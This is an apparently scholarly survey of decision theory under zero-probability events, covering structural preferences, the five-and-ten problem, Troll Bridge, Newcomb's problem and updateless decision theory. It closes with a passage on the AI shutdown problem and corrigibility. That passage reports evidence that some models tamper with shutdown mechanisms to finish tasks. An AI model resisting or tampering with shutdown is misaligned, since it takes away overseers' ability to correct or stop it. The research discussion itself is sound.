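All these methods can require a player to expect sensible behaviour from someone who has just done something the theory ruled out. Selten found this hard to accept. In his chain-store paradox of 1978, one incumbent faces a different newcomer in each of many towns. The incumbent has no reason to fight in the last town, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. In theory, then, the incumbent always shares the market. Yet most people expect it to fight early to scare off later newcomers, and a newcomer who has watched it fight in five towns would be unwise to assume that it will share in the sixth.

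Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, changed the game by adding a tiny chance that the incumbent profits from fighting. While many towns remain, every incumbent then fights, and newcomers stay out. A positive probability, however small, can change behaviour from the first town onward.

An unexpected move can also be evidence of what the player plans to do next. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) describes a game in which Ann can opt out, which gives her and Bob 2 each. If she opts in, they each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, both would choose S if Ann opted in, so she opts out.

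Suppose Ann opts in. Bob could treat this as a slip and still expect her to choose S. But S can earn Ann at most 1, and she has just given up 2, so it would be more sensible for him to conclude that she intends to choose B. Game theorists call this forward induction. If Bob reasons this way, he chooses B, so Ann should opt in. The two readings give opposite predictions about whether Ann opts in, although they differ only in what Bob would believe after an event of probability zero.

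### Beliefs as limits

Myerson's conditional probability systems, introduced into game theory in 1986, describe such beliefs without specifying what caused the surprise. A system lists an agent's probabilities given each event, including events of probability zero. These must satisfy the main axiom for Popper functions, which links probabilities given different conditions. Hammond traces these systems to work by Alfréd Rényi and Ákos Császár in the 1950s. Myerson reached them by taking limits, as Kreps and Wilson had done for beliefs in games. In his theory, though, outcomes in an event of probability zero still don't affect the agent's preferences beforehand.

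Siniscalchi's theory of structural preferences changes that. It starts with a finite list of conditioning events, which are the events the agent might observe while carrying out a plan, plus the event that includes every state. For each conditioning event F, the agent has a probability distribution μ(· given F). These distributions form a consistent conditional probability system if there is a sequence of ordinary distributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, such that

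- each pₖ gives every conditioning event F a positive probability, and
- for every F, pₖ(· given F) approaches μ(· given F) as k grows.

Siniscalchi calls any such sequence a perturbation of μ. It resembles a sequence of trembles, but it need not come from independent mistakes.

Consistency is stronger than Popper's axiom when conditioning events overlap. Suppose an agent thinks *a* twice as likely as *b* given that one of them is true, *b* twice as likely as *c* given that one of those is true, and *c* twice as likely as *a* given that one of those is true. If all three have prior probability zero and these pairs are the only other conditioning events, these beliefs satisfy the axiom. But no sequence of distributions could approach them, because multiplying the three ratios would make *a* eight times as likely as itself.

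The agent prefers act f to act g if, for every perturbation of μ, f has higher expected utility than g under pₖ from some k onward.

The worker again assigns probability 1 to a quiet day and a one-in-four chance to fire given an alarm. In any perturbation, the alarm has a positive probability εₖ that goes to zero, and the chance of fire given the alarm is qₖ, which goes to one quarter. Leave is better than Ignore by εₖ(10qₖ − 1), which is positive once qₖ is above one tenth, so the worker prefers Leave in advance and keeps the key. An offer of a penny still reverses the preference, because the penny's value stays fixed while the advantage of Leave goes to zero.

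### Implausible events

Siniscalchi calls an event implausible if no prize for its occurrence would make the agent accept a worse outcome when it doesn't occur. Formally, an event N is implausible if, for all outcomes x, y and z with y better than z, the agent prefers y for certain to a bet that yields x if N occurs and z if it doesn't.

For an expected-utility agent, the implausible events are the same as Savage's null events, because both are the events with probability zero. For the worker, the alarm is implausible, because the worker wouldn't give up a penny on a quiet day for any prize conditional on an alarm. But the alarm isn't null, because the worker strictly prefers Leave to Ignore, and those plans differ only if the alarm sounds.

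### The carmaker's moonshots

The preference rule explains the choices of the carmaker in Siniscalchi's example. The carmaker is virtually certain that neither battery cars nor fuel-cell cars will work, but researches them if a subsidy covers the whole initial cost. The four possible states are that neither technology works, only batteries work, only fuel cells work, or both work. The firm can research one technology, learn whether it works, and then decide whether to research the other. Suppose either technology alone would earn 100 and the two together 120. Researching a second technology costs 5, and researching the first costs whatever part of its price a subsidy doesn't cover.

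Suppose the firm must pay 1 for the first project. If it researches batteries and they don't work, it loses that 1. As the probability that batteries work goes to zero, the project's expected value approaches −1 under every perturbation, so the firm declines.

With a full subsidy, the firm loses nothing if batteries fail. The plan is then worth 100 times the probability that they work, which is positive at every step of every perturbation. So the firm strictly prefers researching batteries to doing nothing, even though it assigns success probability zero. The same is true of fuel cells.

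Which technology the firm should research first depends on what it believes would follow a success. Suppose it thinks that if one of batteries and fuel cells works, the other certainly doesn't. One perturbation of these beliefs gives "only batteries" probability 1/(k + 1) and "only fuel cells" probability 1/(k + 1)². As k grows, batteries become ever more likely to work relative to fuel cells, so the battery plan is better. Swapping the two probabilities gives another perturbation of the same beliefs, under which the fuel-cell plan is better. Since neither plan is better under both perturbations, the firm has no preference between the plans.

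Now suppose the firm thinks that if batteries work, there is an even chance that fuel cells do too, and that if fuel cells work, batteries certainly do. The state in which both work makes up half of the probability that batteries work and all of the probability that fuel cells work, so every perturbation eventually makes batteries about twice as likely to work as fuel cells. The firm therefore prefers a plan to research only batteries over a plan to research only fuel cells.

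These beliefs also affect what the agent plans to do after a success. Under the first set, also researching fuel cells would waste 5. Under the second, it would raise the expected profit from 100 to (115 + 95)/2 = 105.

### What the theory gives up

Structural preferences keep two of the usual axioms for expected utility only where all the events involved are plausible. One of these axioms is continuity. It fails for implausible events much as it did for lexicographic preferences, because even a tiny chance of a sure profit outweighs any bet on an implausible event.

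The other is negative transitivity, which says that if an agent doesn't prefer f to g and doesn't prefer g to h, then it doesn't prefer f to h. Under its first set of beliefs, the carmaker doesn't prefer a bet paying 200 on batteries to one paying 100 on fuel cells, because fuel cells might be far more likely. Nor does it prefer the fuel-cell bet to one paying 100 on batteries, because batteries might be more likely. But it prefers 200 on batteries to 100 on batteries, which violates the axiom. The firm can't compare the two technologies. If it were instead indifferent between the first two bets and between the last two, it would also be indifferent between 200 and 100 on batteries.

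Much of the standard theory still holds. Strict preference remains transitive, mixing two acts with a third doesn't change their order, and an act that yields something at least as good in every state is never worse. If one removes the implausible part of any conditioning event, preferences about what remains follow expected utility exactly. Siniscalchi also requires every conditioning event to matter to some preference, which prevents the alarm from being null.

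In June 2026, Siniscalchi proved that these axioms determine a unique system of conditional beliefs and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The agent must have every strict preference that the structural rule derives from those beliefs and that utility function. In this sense, structural preferences depart from expected utility as little as possible while still letting an observer use choices made in advance to infer what the agent would believe after an implausible event.

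An agent who satisfies the axioms may have preferences beyond the structural ones. For instance, a carmaker that always used the first perturbation above would rank batteries over fuel cells. A second theorem adds a weakened form of continuity, which rules out all but structural preferences.

"Smallest" is relative to that list of axioms, and the theory also depends on which events count as conditioning events. In one of Siniscalchi's examples, Ann can stop and get 0, or continue and get 1 if Bob does something she is sure he won't do, and 0 otherwise. If the game includes a point after Bob's surprising move where Ann has only one available action, she strictly prefers to continue. Without that point, she can rationally stop. It seems wrong for a point where she has nothing to decide to make this difference. Siniscalchi's solution is to count only points where the agent has a real choice,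 but then Ann may pass up a chance of 1 even though continuing can't leave her worse off. Lexicographic agents who give every state positive probability somewhere on their list never pass up such a chance.

### Asking people about events they have ruled out

Siniscalchi developed the theory partly to make beliefs at unreached points measurable. Economists normally find out what people believe by offering them bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether Bob, in the game above, would expect Ann to choose S if she opted in. If she opts out, the game never reaches the point where the experimenter could offer Bob that bet. The experimenter could ask for Bob's beliefs at the start and update them, but if Bob was sure Ann would opt out, the update gives 0/0. Forcing Ann to opt in would change what Bob learns from it, because the reason to expect B is that she freely gave up 2.

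In the 2022 procedure, all players start by reporting a complete strategy and choosing a bet. For example, Bob can choose a bet that pays 1 if Ann's reported strategy is to opt in and then choose S, or one that pays 0.5 if she reports any strategy that opts in. The experimenter then picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the others' reported strategies. The chosen player receives the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus for playing as reported, each with equal chance. Everyone else gets a fixed amount.

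Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will report opting out, but thinks that if she opted in she would choose S. If he maximised expected utility, he would be indifferent between the bets, since he expects both to pay nothing. Siniscalchi constructs a sequential equilibrium in which he takes the second, so the experimenter learns nothing from his choice. With structural preferences he strictly prefers the first, because every perturbation gives opting in positive probability and the first bet is eventually worth almost twice as much as the second. Siniscalchi proves that if Bob chooses the first bet, his conditional probability for S is at least one half, and that the procedure does not change the players' reasons for choosing strategies in the original game. The bonus gives players a reason to report truthfully what they would do, even after surprises.

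The procedure works only for people who break ties in this way. If Bob maximises expected utility, he may answer at random. Even with structural preferences, he would answer at random if thinking about the question took a little effort.

### When a missing ranking helps

A carmaker with lexicographic preferences would need a view on which of its two moonshots was more likely to succeed, even if it knew too little about either to compare them. In a 2020 version of the theory, Siniscalchi described structural preference as a rule under which the agent prefers f to g if every lexicographic system that fits its conditional beliefs ranks f higher. Truman Bewley's theory of decisions under uncertainty uses a similar rule, with ordinary probability distributions in place of lexicographic systems.

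Leaving acts unranked is useful when an outsider is trying to learn what an agent believes, because any extra ranking of surprises would have to come from the theorist's assumptions or from an arbitrary choice by the agent. It also accurately describes many plans for remote events. The agent can still choose, because strict preference is transitive and so any finite set of options contains at least one to which no other is strictly preferred.

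The drawback is that small stakes can prevent a ranking that seems clear. In Siniscalchi's 2020 example, Apple plans for rivals developing folding screens, though it is certain they won't. One plan is better by 1 if Samsung develops a folding phone but no folding tablet, which is what Apple would expect if Samsung succeeded with a phone. If the other plan is better by even 0.001 should Huawei succeed, Apple can no longer rank the two, because its beliefs allow Huawei's success to be thousands of times more likely than Samsung's.

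Unranked options can also lead to bad sequences of choices. The carmaker could swap a bet of 200 on batteries for a bet of 100 on fuel cells, and then swap that for a bet of 100 on batteries. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a strictly worse bet than it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing the second swap, but this adds a rule for choosing that its preferences don't contain.

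## Actions the agent knows it will not take, and outcomes a perfect predictor excludes

An agent can also be certain about its own behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may give probability zero to taking the lift. But to choose the stairs for a reason, they have to compare the stairs with the lift, so they need a view about what would happen if an event of probability zero occurred.

A program that knows its own code may be unable to leave its choices open while it deliberates, as people usually can. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. It points out that standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's action follows logically from its code and input, so a program that knows both and reasons perfectly gives probability 1 to the action it will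 take and probability 0 to every other option.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought that agents should not assign probabilities to the options they are deliberating about, because an agent cannot deliberate about what to do and predict it at the same time. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, side with later writers who think that an agent can do both.

### Two ways to value an option

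Evidential decision theory values an act A by the outcomes the agent would expect on learning that it had done A. Jeffrey's theory is of this kind, so the gap it left in the fire alarm example also arises for the agent's own options. If P(A) is zero, the value of A is undefined.

Causal decision theory instead evaluates an act A by what would happen if the agent did A. On the usual interpretation, which Kment describes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, we consider worlds that match the actual one until about the time of the act, then depart from it just enough for the agent to do A. If the laws of nature made A impossible, those worlds contain a small "miracle". In Judea Pearl's version, we draw a graph of causes and effects, cut every link leading into the agent's action, and set the action to A. Neither method divides by P(A), so an act of probability zero can still have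 a value.

Causal decision theory therefore seems to avoid the problem. But Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that applying it first requires a graph in which the action is a single node, which is hard to draw if the agent is a large collection of transistors or runs on several machines at once.

### The five-and-ten problem

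Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that gets this wrong. Write A for the amount it takes and U for the amount it ends up with, which is always the same. The program knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form

"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

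In ordinary logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Let S be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The program can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. A long enough search will find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the 5.
3. It then has 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It did not take the 10, so "if A = 10" is false and the second half of S is true as well.
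5. So if there is a proof of S, S is true.

Under Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The program can prove step 5, so it can prove S. With enough time, it finds the proof and takes the 5.

The program rejects the 10 because it has proved "if I take the 10, I get 0", which is true only because it rejects the 10. Further reasoning won't correct the mistake, because everything the program has proved is true.

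We could change the program so that it searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds. It would then take the 10, because "5 gives 5 and 10 gives 10" is very easy to prove. But Demski and Garrabrant note that this depends on the world being simple. In a world that behaves the same way but is harder to predict, the legitimate proof is longer while the spurious one is almost the same length, so the program may find the spurious one first.

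A comment titled *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to using the logical "if" instead of the "if" in "what would happen if". This seems right, but we still need an account of the second "if" that a program can apply to itself.

An evidential agent could use a Popper function to get probabilities given an act it is sure it won't perform, much as Joyce does within causal decision theory. But the axioms allow the function to give "I get 0" probability 1 on the supposition that the agent takes the 10, as we would expect from Pruss's result about mixing Popper functions. Harper's rule of minimal change doesn't exclude this either. An agent that is sure it will take the 5 accepts both "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get 0", read as material conditionals. When it supposes that it takes the 10, it has to give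 up one of them, and the rule doesn't determine which.

It is not enough for the agent to be slightly unsure what it will do, either. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go badly too. The probability of disaster given that it goes right is now well defined and high, but this is a bad reason for always going left. Selten's trembling hands had a similar weakness, because a player's beliefs after a surprise depended on which mistakes were likely.

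### Acting against one's own predictions

One repair is to ensure that the agent can never rule out an option. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will not take some action takes that action at once. If its logic is consistent, no such proof can exist, because the agent would immediately make the conclusion false. An agent that reasons with probabilities can follow a similar rule and take any action to which it gives probability zero. As long as its reasoning is sound, the rule is never triggered, so every option has positive probability and the ratio formula works again.

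*Troll Bridge*, a post in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, shows what can go wrong. A traveller can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason", which includes crossing because of the chicken rule, a troll will blow up the bridge and the payoff will be −10.

Suppose the traveller gives probability 1 to anything it can prove and follows these rules. If it gives crossing or wading probability zero, it takes that option. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it, and wades if the two tie. Let T be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

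1. Suppose there is a proof of T, and suppose the traveller crosses anyway.
2. It cannot have crossed because crossing looked better, since it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from wading.
3. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blew up the bridge.
4. So if there is a proof of T, T is true.

By Löb's theorem, the traveller can prove T, so it becomes certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, and it wades. But if the traveller had crossed because crossing looked better, the bridge would have held.

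The traveller wades because it gives zero probability to reaching the other side safely, not out of caution, and it would still wade if the explosion lowered its payoff by only 0.000001. Demski thinks it should be unsure whether its own reasoning is sound and weigh a small risk against a gain of 10.

A reader's comment below the post defends the traveller. In the reader's version, the traveller crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, and the troll blows up the bridge if the traveller's logic is inconsistent. No consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency, so a traveller that had proved the bridge safe would have to be inconsistent, and it should not cross. Demski accepts that an agent which acts only on proofs has reason to stay off the bridge, but not that it should be certain of an explosion. We should work out where a chess move leads before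 we decide that only a fool would make it. Otherwise we may avoid a good move because it looks foolish, when our avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

Agents without the chicken rule can reject good options because of spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls, but adding the rule makes them vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Demski calls this a catch-22. Demski doesn't expect to meet many trolls, and uses the example to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

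### Exploring at random

Another repair is for the agent to pick an action at random with some small probability ε, so that it occasionally tries every action. Programs that learn from rewards often do this. Unlike Selten's hypothetical trembles, these random choices actually happen, so the agent can learn from them. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times, it will sometimes take the 10 and find that it gets 10.

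This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take an action whenever it gives that action a probability below ε. This is the chicken rule with a threshold of ε instead of zero.

An agent that explores at random learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which can be quite different from what happens when it takes that action as a matter of policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants to hire a person who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A theft on a rare random impulse may be profitable, because the interviewer cannot foresee it and may not think a single lapse worth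 punishing. An applicant who learned from such thefts that stealing is profitable, and became a thief, would not get the job.

Troll Bridge also has a version for agents that explore, in which the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. The same kind of proof applies. Demski reports that it applies even to an agent that uses logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

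The agents that reason about themselves are vulnerable whatever they initially believe about the bridge. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning is vulnerable only if it starts out pessimistic. It then crosses only when exploring, and the troll's response confirms its pessimism. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses on purpose and comes to no harm.

### Reasoning from a logical impossibility

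If a program's action follows from its code, then it is contradictory to suppose that the program does something else. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, we can say how internet security would fail if P were equal to NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That claim would still seem right if someone proved that P and NP are different. Formally, though, a contradiction implies everything, so no consequence of it is better supported than any other.

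Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal decision theorist gives the other program some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting is better whatever p is. But the programs are identical, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt to do better extends Pearl's graphs.

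The extended graph therefore includes a node for the output of the algorithm that both programs run. If we set that node to "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets 2. If we set it to "defect", each gets 1, so the program should cooperate.

It is unclear how to draw such a graph in general. The other program may run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in a disguised form. It may copy the first program 80 per cent of the time and do the opposite otherwise, and then the graph also needs a source of randomness, though cooperating still has the higher expected payoff (1.6 against 1.4). If the other program only predicts the first one, using a rough model of it, nobody has a rule for how changing one algorithm's output should change the other's.

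The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The procedure starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably leads to it. If there is none, it moves to the next-best outcome, and so on. With the two copies, it finds no action that provably yields 3, then finds that cooperating provably yields 2.

The search can give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the search to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low. Since that program never outputs Med, "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is provable. If the search checks Med before High, it returns Med. The excluded option looks better than it is here, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it looked worse. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version in which an agent is so sure it will never take the 5 that it can prove the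 5 is worth any amount.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that this error does no harm when the procedure reasons about its own action. If the procedure could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. Since it looks for the best outcome first, it would take either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. So if the logic is consistent, either the agent gets the best outcome or it cannot rule out any of its options. The order of the search therefore serves the same purpose as a chicken rule. The original version of Troll Bridge is about this kind of agent, which refuses to cross.

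The procedure also finds only provable outcomes, and it needs an imaginary device that can settle whether a proof exists. In a world with any randomness, it would have to average over outcomes, so it would need probabilities conditional on an action it does not take. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory general method exists. A later forum post, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, suggests that an agent should treat reliably making a choice as equivalent to committing to it beforehand. A commenter agrees that this solves the five-and-ten problem, but says it amounts to causal decision theory and may fail on other problems that proof search was meant to solve.

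### Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor

In the cases so far, the excluded event is an act. A predictor can exclude particular combinations of an act and a state of the world while leaving every act and every state possible.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it foresaw that you would take both. If you are certain that the predictor is right, two of the four cells cannot occur:

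| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 (excluded) |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (excluded) | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist uses only the remaining cells and takes one box, to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. A causal decision theorist gives the opaque box the same probability p of being full whichever choice they make. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so they take both.

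In *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, Oesterheld (2017) looks for a principle basic enough for both sides to accept, and proposes that impossible outcomes should not affect a choice. To test causal decision theory against this principle, suppose that taking both boxes when the opaque one is full, which a perfect predictor excludes, would pay nothing instead of $1,001,000. If p is your probability that the opaque box is full, taking both is now worth $1,000(1 − p), and causal decision theory recommends taking one box when p is more than 1 in 1,001. Its recommendation can therefore depend on a payoff that you are certain nobody will receive.

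Payoffs on Savage's null events also make no difference, but Oesterheld's principle applies to cells rather than events. The event that the opaque box is full isn't null, since the box may well be full, but the cell in which it is full and you take both boxes has probability zero.

### The causal theorist's reply

The usual defence of taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed. Taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. A friend who could see inside would advise you to take both either way. On this view, the excluded cells describe what would have happened if you had chosen differently, and we need them to say whether you chose well. Suppose you are sure that you will take both, and therefore sure that the opaque box is empty. "If I took only the opaque box, I would get nothing" then looks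 like the spurious "if I took the 10, I would get 0". The causal theorist will say that the first is true because the box is empty, and the second is false because the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars.

People who take one box do end up richer. Spencer and Wells attribute the difference to how much money was already in the room, which the person choosing cannot affect. The room almost always holds more than a million dollars for someone who reliably takes one box, and $1,000 for someone who reliably takes both.

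This answer isn't available in another of Spencer and Wells's examples. You can take an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. A predictor called the Frustrater put all $100 in B if it predicted you would take A, all of it in A if it predicted you would take B, and $50 in each if it predicted you would take the envelope. The envelope and boxes therefore hold $140 in total whatever it predicted. Causal decision theory never recommends the envelope, because the expected values of A and B always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. But if the Frustrater is infallible, whichever box you take is empty. The boxes look valuable only because the calculation includes outcomes that an infallible predictor excludes. Spencer and Wells, who favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, think that a rational agent must take the envelope even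 when the Frustrater is merely reliable. They reject the causal rule here because an agent who follows it and knows which box it will take also knows that the other box would have been better.

The irrelevance principle should exclude an outcome from the assessment of an act only if the outcome has probability zero given that act. A comment beneath *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* paraphrases an argument by Gary Drescher: a rational person never walks into traffic, so it is impossible that they will be hit, so they may as well cross the road. This reasoning wrongly counts being hit as impossible merely because the person won't walk into traffic. The principle should keep that outcome, which is likely given that they do, while still excluding $1,001,000 from the assessment of taking both boxes, since getting that amount has probability zero given that act.

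If you already know which option you will choose, the other has probability zero, and you can't use the ratio formula to work out what is impossible given that you choose it. The principle doesn't determine what to hold fixed when you imagine taking the other option, so both sides of the dispute have to settle that on other grounds. One side holds fixed that the predictor is right, and the other holds fixed what is in the box.

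### Holding the past and the laws fixed

Kment proposes that an agent should hold fixed every fact that it is certain its decision doesn't affect. Worlds that contradict such a fact are irrelevant. He supports this with an example from Arif Ahmed. Suppose you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and the payoffs depend on what the past and the laws determine:

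| | They determine that you keep it down | They determine that you raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 (excluded) | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 (excluded) |

Raising your arm is better by $9 in both columns, so the standard causal theory recommends it. But anyone who raises their arm loses $1, and anyone who keeps it down wins $1. The case involves no predictor or hidden box. Kment and Ahmed both think you should keep your arm down, and it is hard to disagree.

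Joyce defends the causal verdict in a similar case. He argues that if the past and the laws of nature leave you only one option, you are not really making a choice, so you should compare your options assuming both are open. Kment replies with a bet. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the case in which determinism is true and bet against it to win $1, even if you are nearly certain that determinism is true.

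Other causal theorists blame the account of "what would happen if" rather than causal decision theory itself. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that knowing the consequences of your choice in advance raises no new problem for the theory. He thinks some of the supposed problems are problems for theories of supposition instead. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) suggests evaluating some acts at impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently but the past and the laws of nature are unchanged.

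Kment's theory agrees with evidential decision theory when you are certain that unaffected facts determine your choice, and with causal decision theory when you are certain that they don't. In between, it takes a weighted average. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you are 99 per cent confident in the predictor and think the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. If you believe that the past fixes only the chances of your choosing each option, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. These values stay the same whether you think the chance of one option is 0.99, 0.999 or 0.9999, but they change abruptly to $990,000 and $11,000 once you are certain that the past determines your choice.

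Kment accepts the jump. He thinks you should assess each option on the assumption that the facts your choice doesn't affect allow it. If those facts leave only one option open, assuming that they allow you to take one box amounts to assuming that you do take it. That is strong evidence that the opaque box is full. If they leave both options open, the assumption gives you no evidence.

Ahmed, in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. This limits what the principle that impossible outcomes are irrelevant can establish. If the predictor has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, no outcome is impossible, so the principle gives no reason against taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory doesn't need the principle.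 If the predictor is right with probability q whichever option you choose, the theory recommends taking one box whenever q is above 0.5005, and q = 1 is not a special case.

### Impossible at what time?

Which outcomes are impossible also depends on what you know when you decide. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only for people who would take it alone even if they saw it empty. You see that it is empty, so the million is now excluded as well. Taking only the large box would get you nothing, so it seems obvious that you should take the $1,000, but the predictor left the large box empty because you would reason this way.

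Readers of the "Fake Options" post disagreed about this case. One held that you should take only the empty box, because people who are prepared to do that never see it empty. Another replied that the box is empty even though it should never have been, so a sensible person takes the $1,000. The million is impossible only from the second reader's point of view, which is that of someone choosing an act for the situation at hand. The first reader was choosing a plan for every situation in which the predictor might place someone.

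### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a case that separates these two points of view without asking anyone to act against a prediction. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of ½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950. Once you know the coin has landed tails, the world in which you win $10,000 has probability zero, and paying costs you $100.

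*Embedded Agency* gives an equivalent game with no eccentric benefactor. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating what he believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of person who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, so she would have lost a dollar with a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card, even though showing a low card once she has seen it saves her 25 cents.

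An agent that conditionalises gives the high-card world probability zero, so what happens there no longer affects its choice. A ranked list of distributions would make no difference, because even if the high-card world kept a place lower on the list, the 25 cents at stake in the first distribution would decide the choice. To keep her secret, Alice has to give a world she knows is not actual the same weight as before.

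She would do this if she followed updateless decision theory, which grew out of a proposal Wei Dai made in 2009. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have committed to earlier, given its beliefs at that time. It pays the $100, hides the low card and takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Unlike Easwaran's learner, it still has a reason to consider possibilities it has ruled out, because other people's predictions may depend on how it treats those possibilities.

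The best argument for this policy is that an agent that updates would want to change itself. Before the deal, Alice would pay up to 25 cents for a device that kept her from showing her card. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents will keep their own properties over time, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

A critic can accept all this and still deny that Alice should hide her card now. If she had been able to commit herself to hiding it, she should have done so, as ordinary expected utility implies. But she made no such commitment, and hiding the card now costs her 25 cents for the sake of a world that does not exist. The dispute seems to come down to whether we are assessing acts or plans, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

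Demski and Garrabrant raise a more practical difficulty with updateless decision theory, which makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities, so the earlier self does not know enough to make all the decisions.

Possibilities that the earlier self foresaw but gave probability zero also cause trouble. When the office alarm sounds at ten, an updateless worker still judges plans by the nine o'clock probabilities, which gave the alarm probability zero, so Leave and Ignore tie. Conditional beliefs about alarms don't help, because the worker never conditions on the alarm. A second distribution could break the tie, but it matters only when plans tie under the first. Suppose a predictor pays a penny on quiet days to workers who would ignore an alarm. An updateless worker with a ranked list of distributions will then stay at the desk while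 the alarm rings, because ignoring alarms earns a penny on quiet days, even though today is not one.

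## Designing an agent to act as if shutdown could not happen

Some AI researchers have tried to design agents that act as though nobody will ever switch them off, because such an agent has no reason to stop people from switching it off. But it also has no reason to prepare for shutdown, and it may even use its off switch to escape bad luck.

### The shutdown problem

An agent that is off can't pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that lacks this reason. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues use this problem as a small test case for corrigibility, a disposition to accept or assist correction by authorised people. At the time, people could simply stop any existing AI system. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recorded agent tasks into shutdown tests, cites evidence that some models now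 tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

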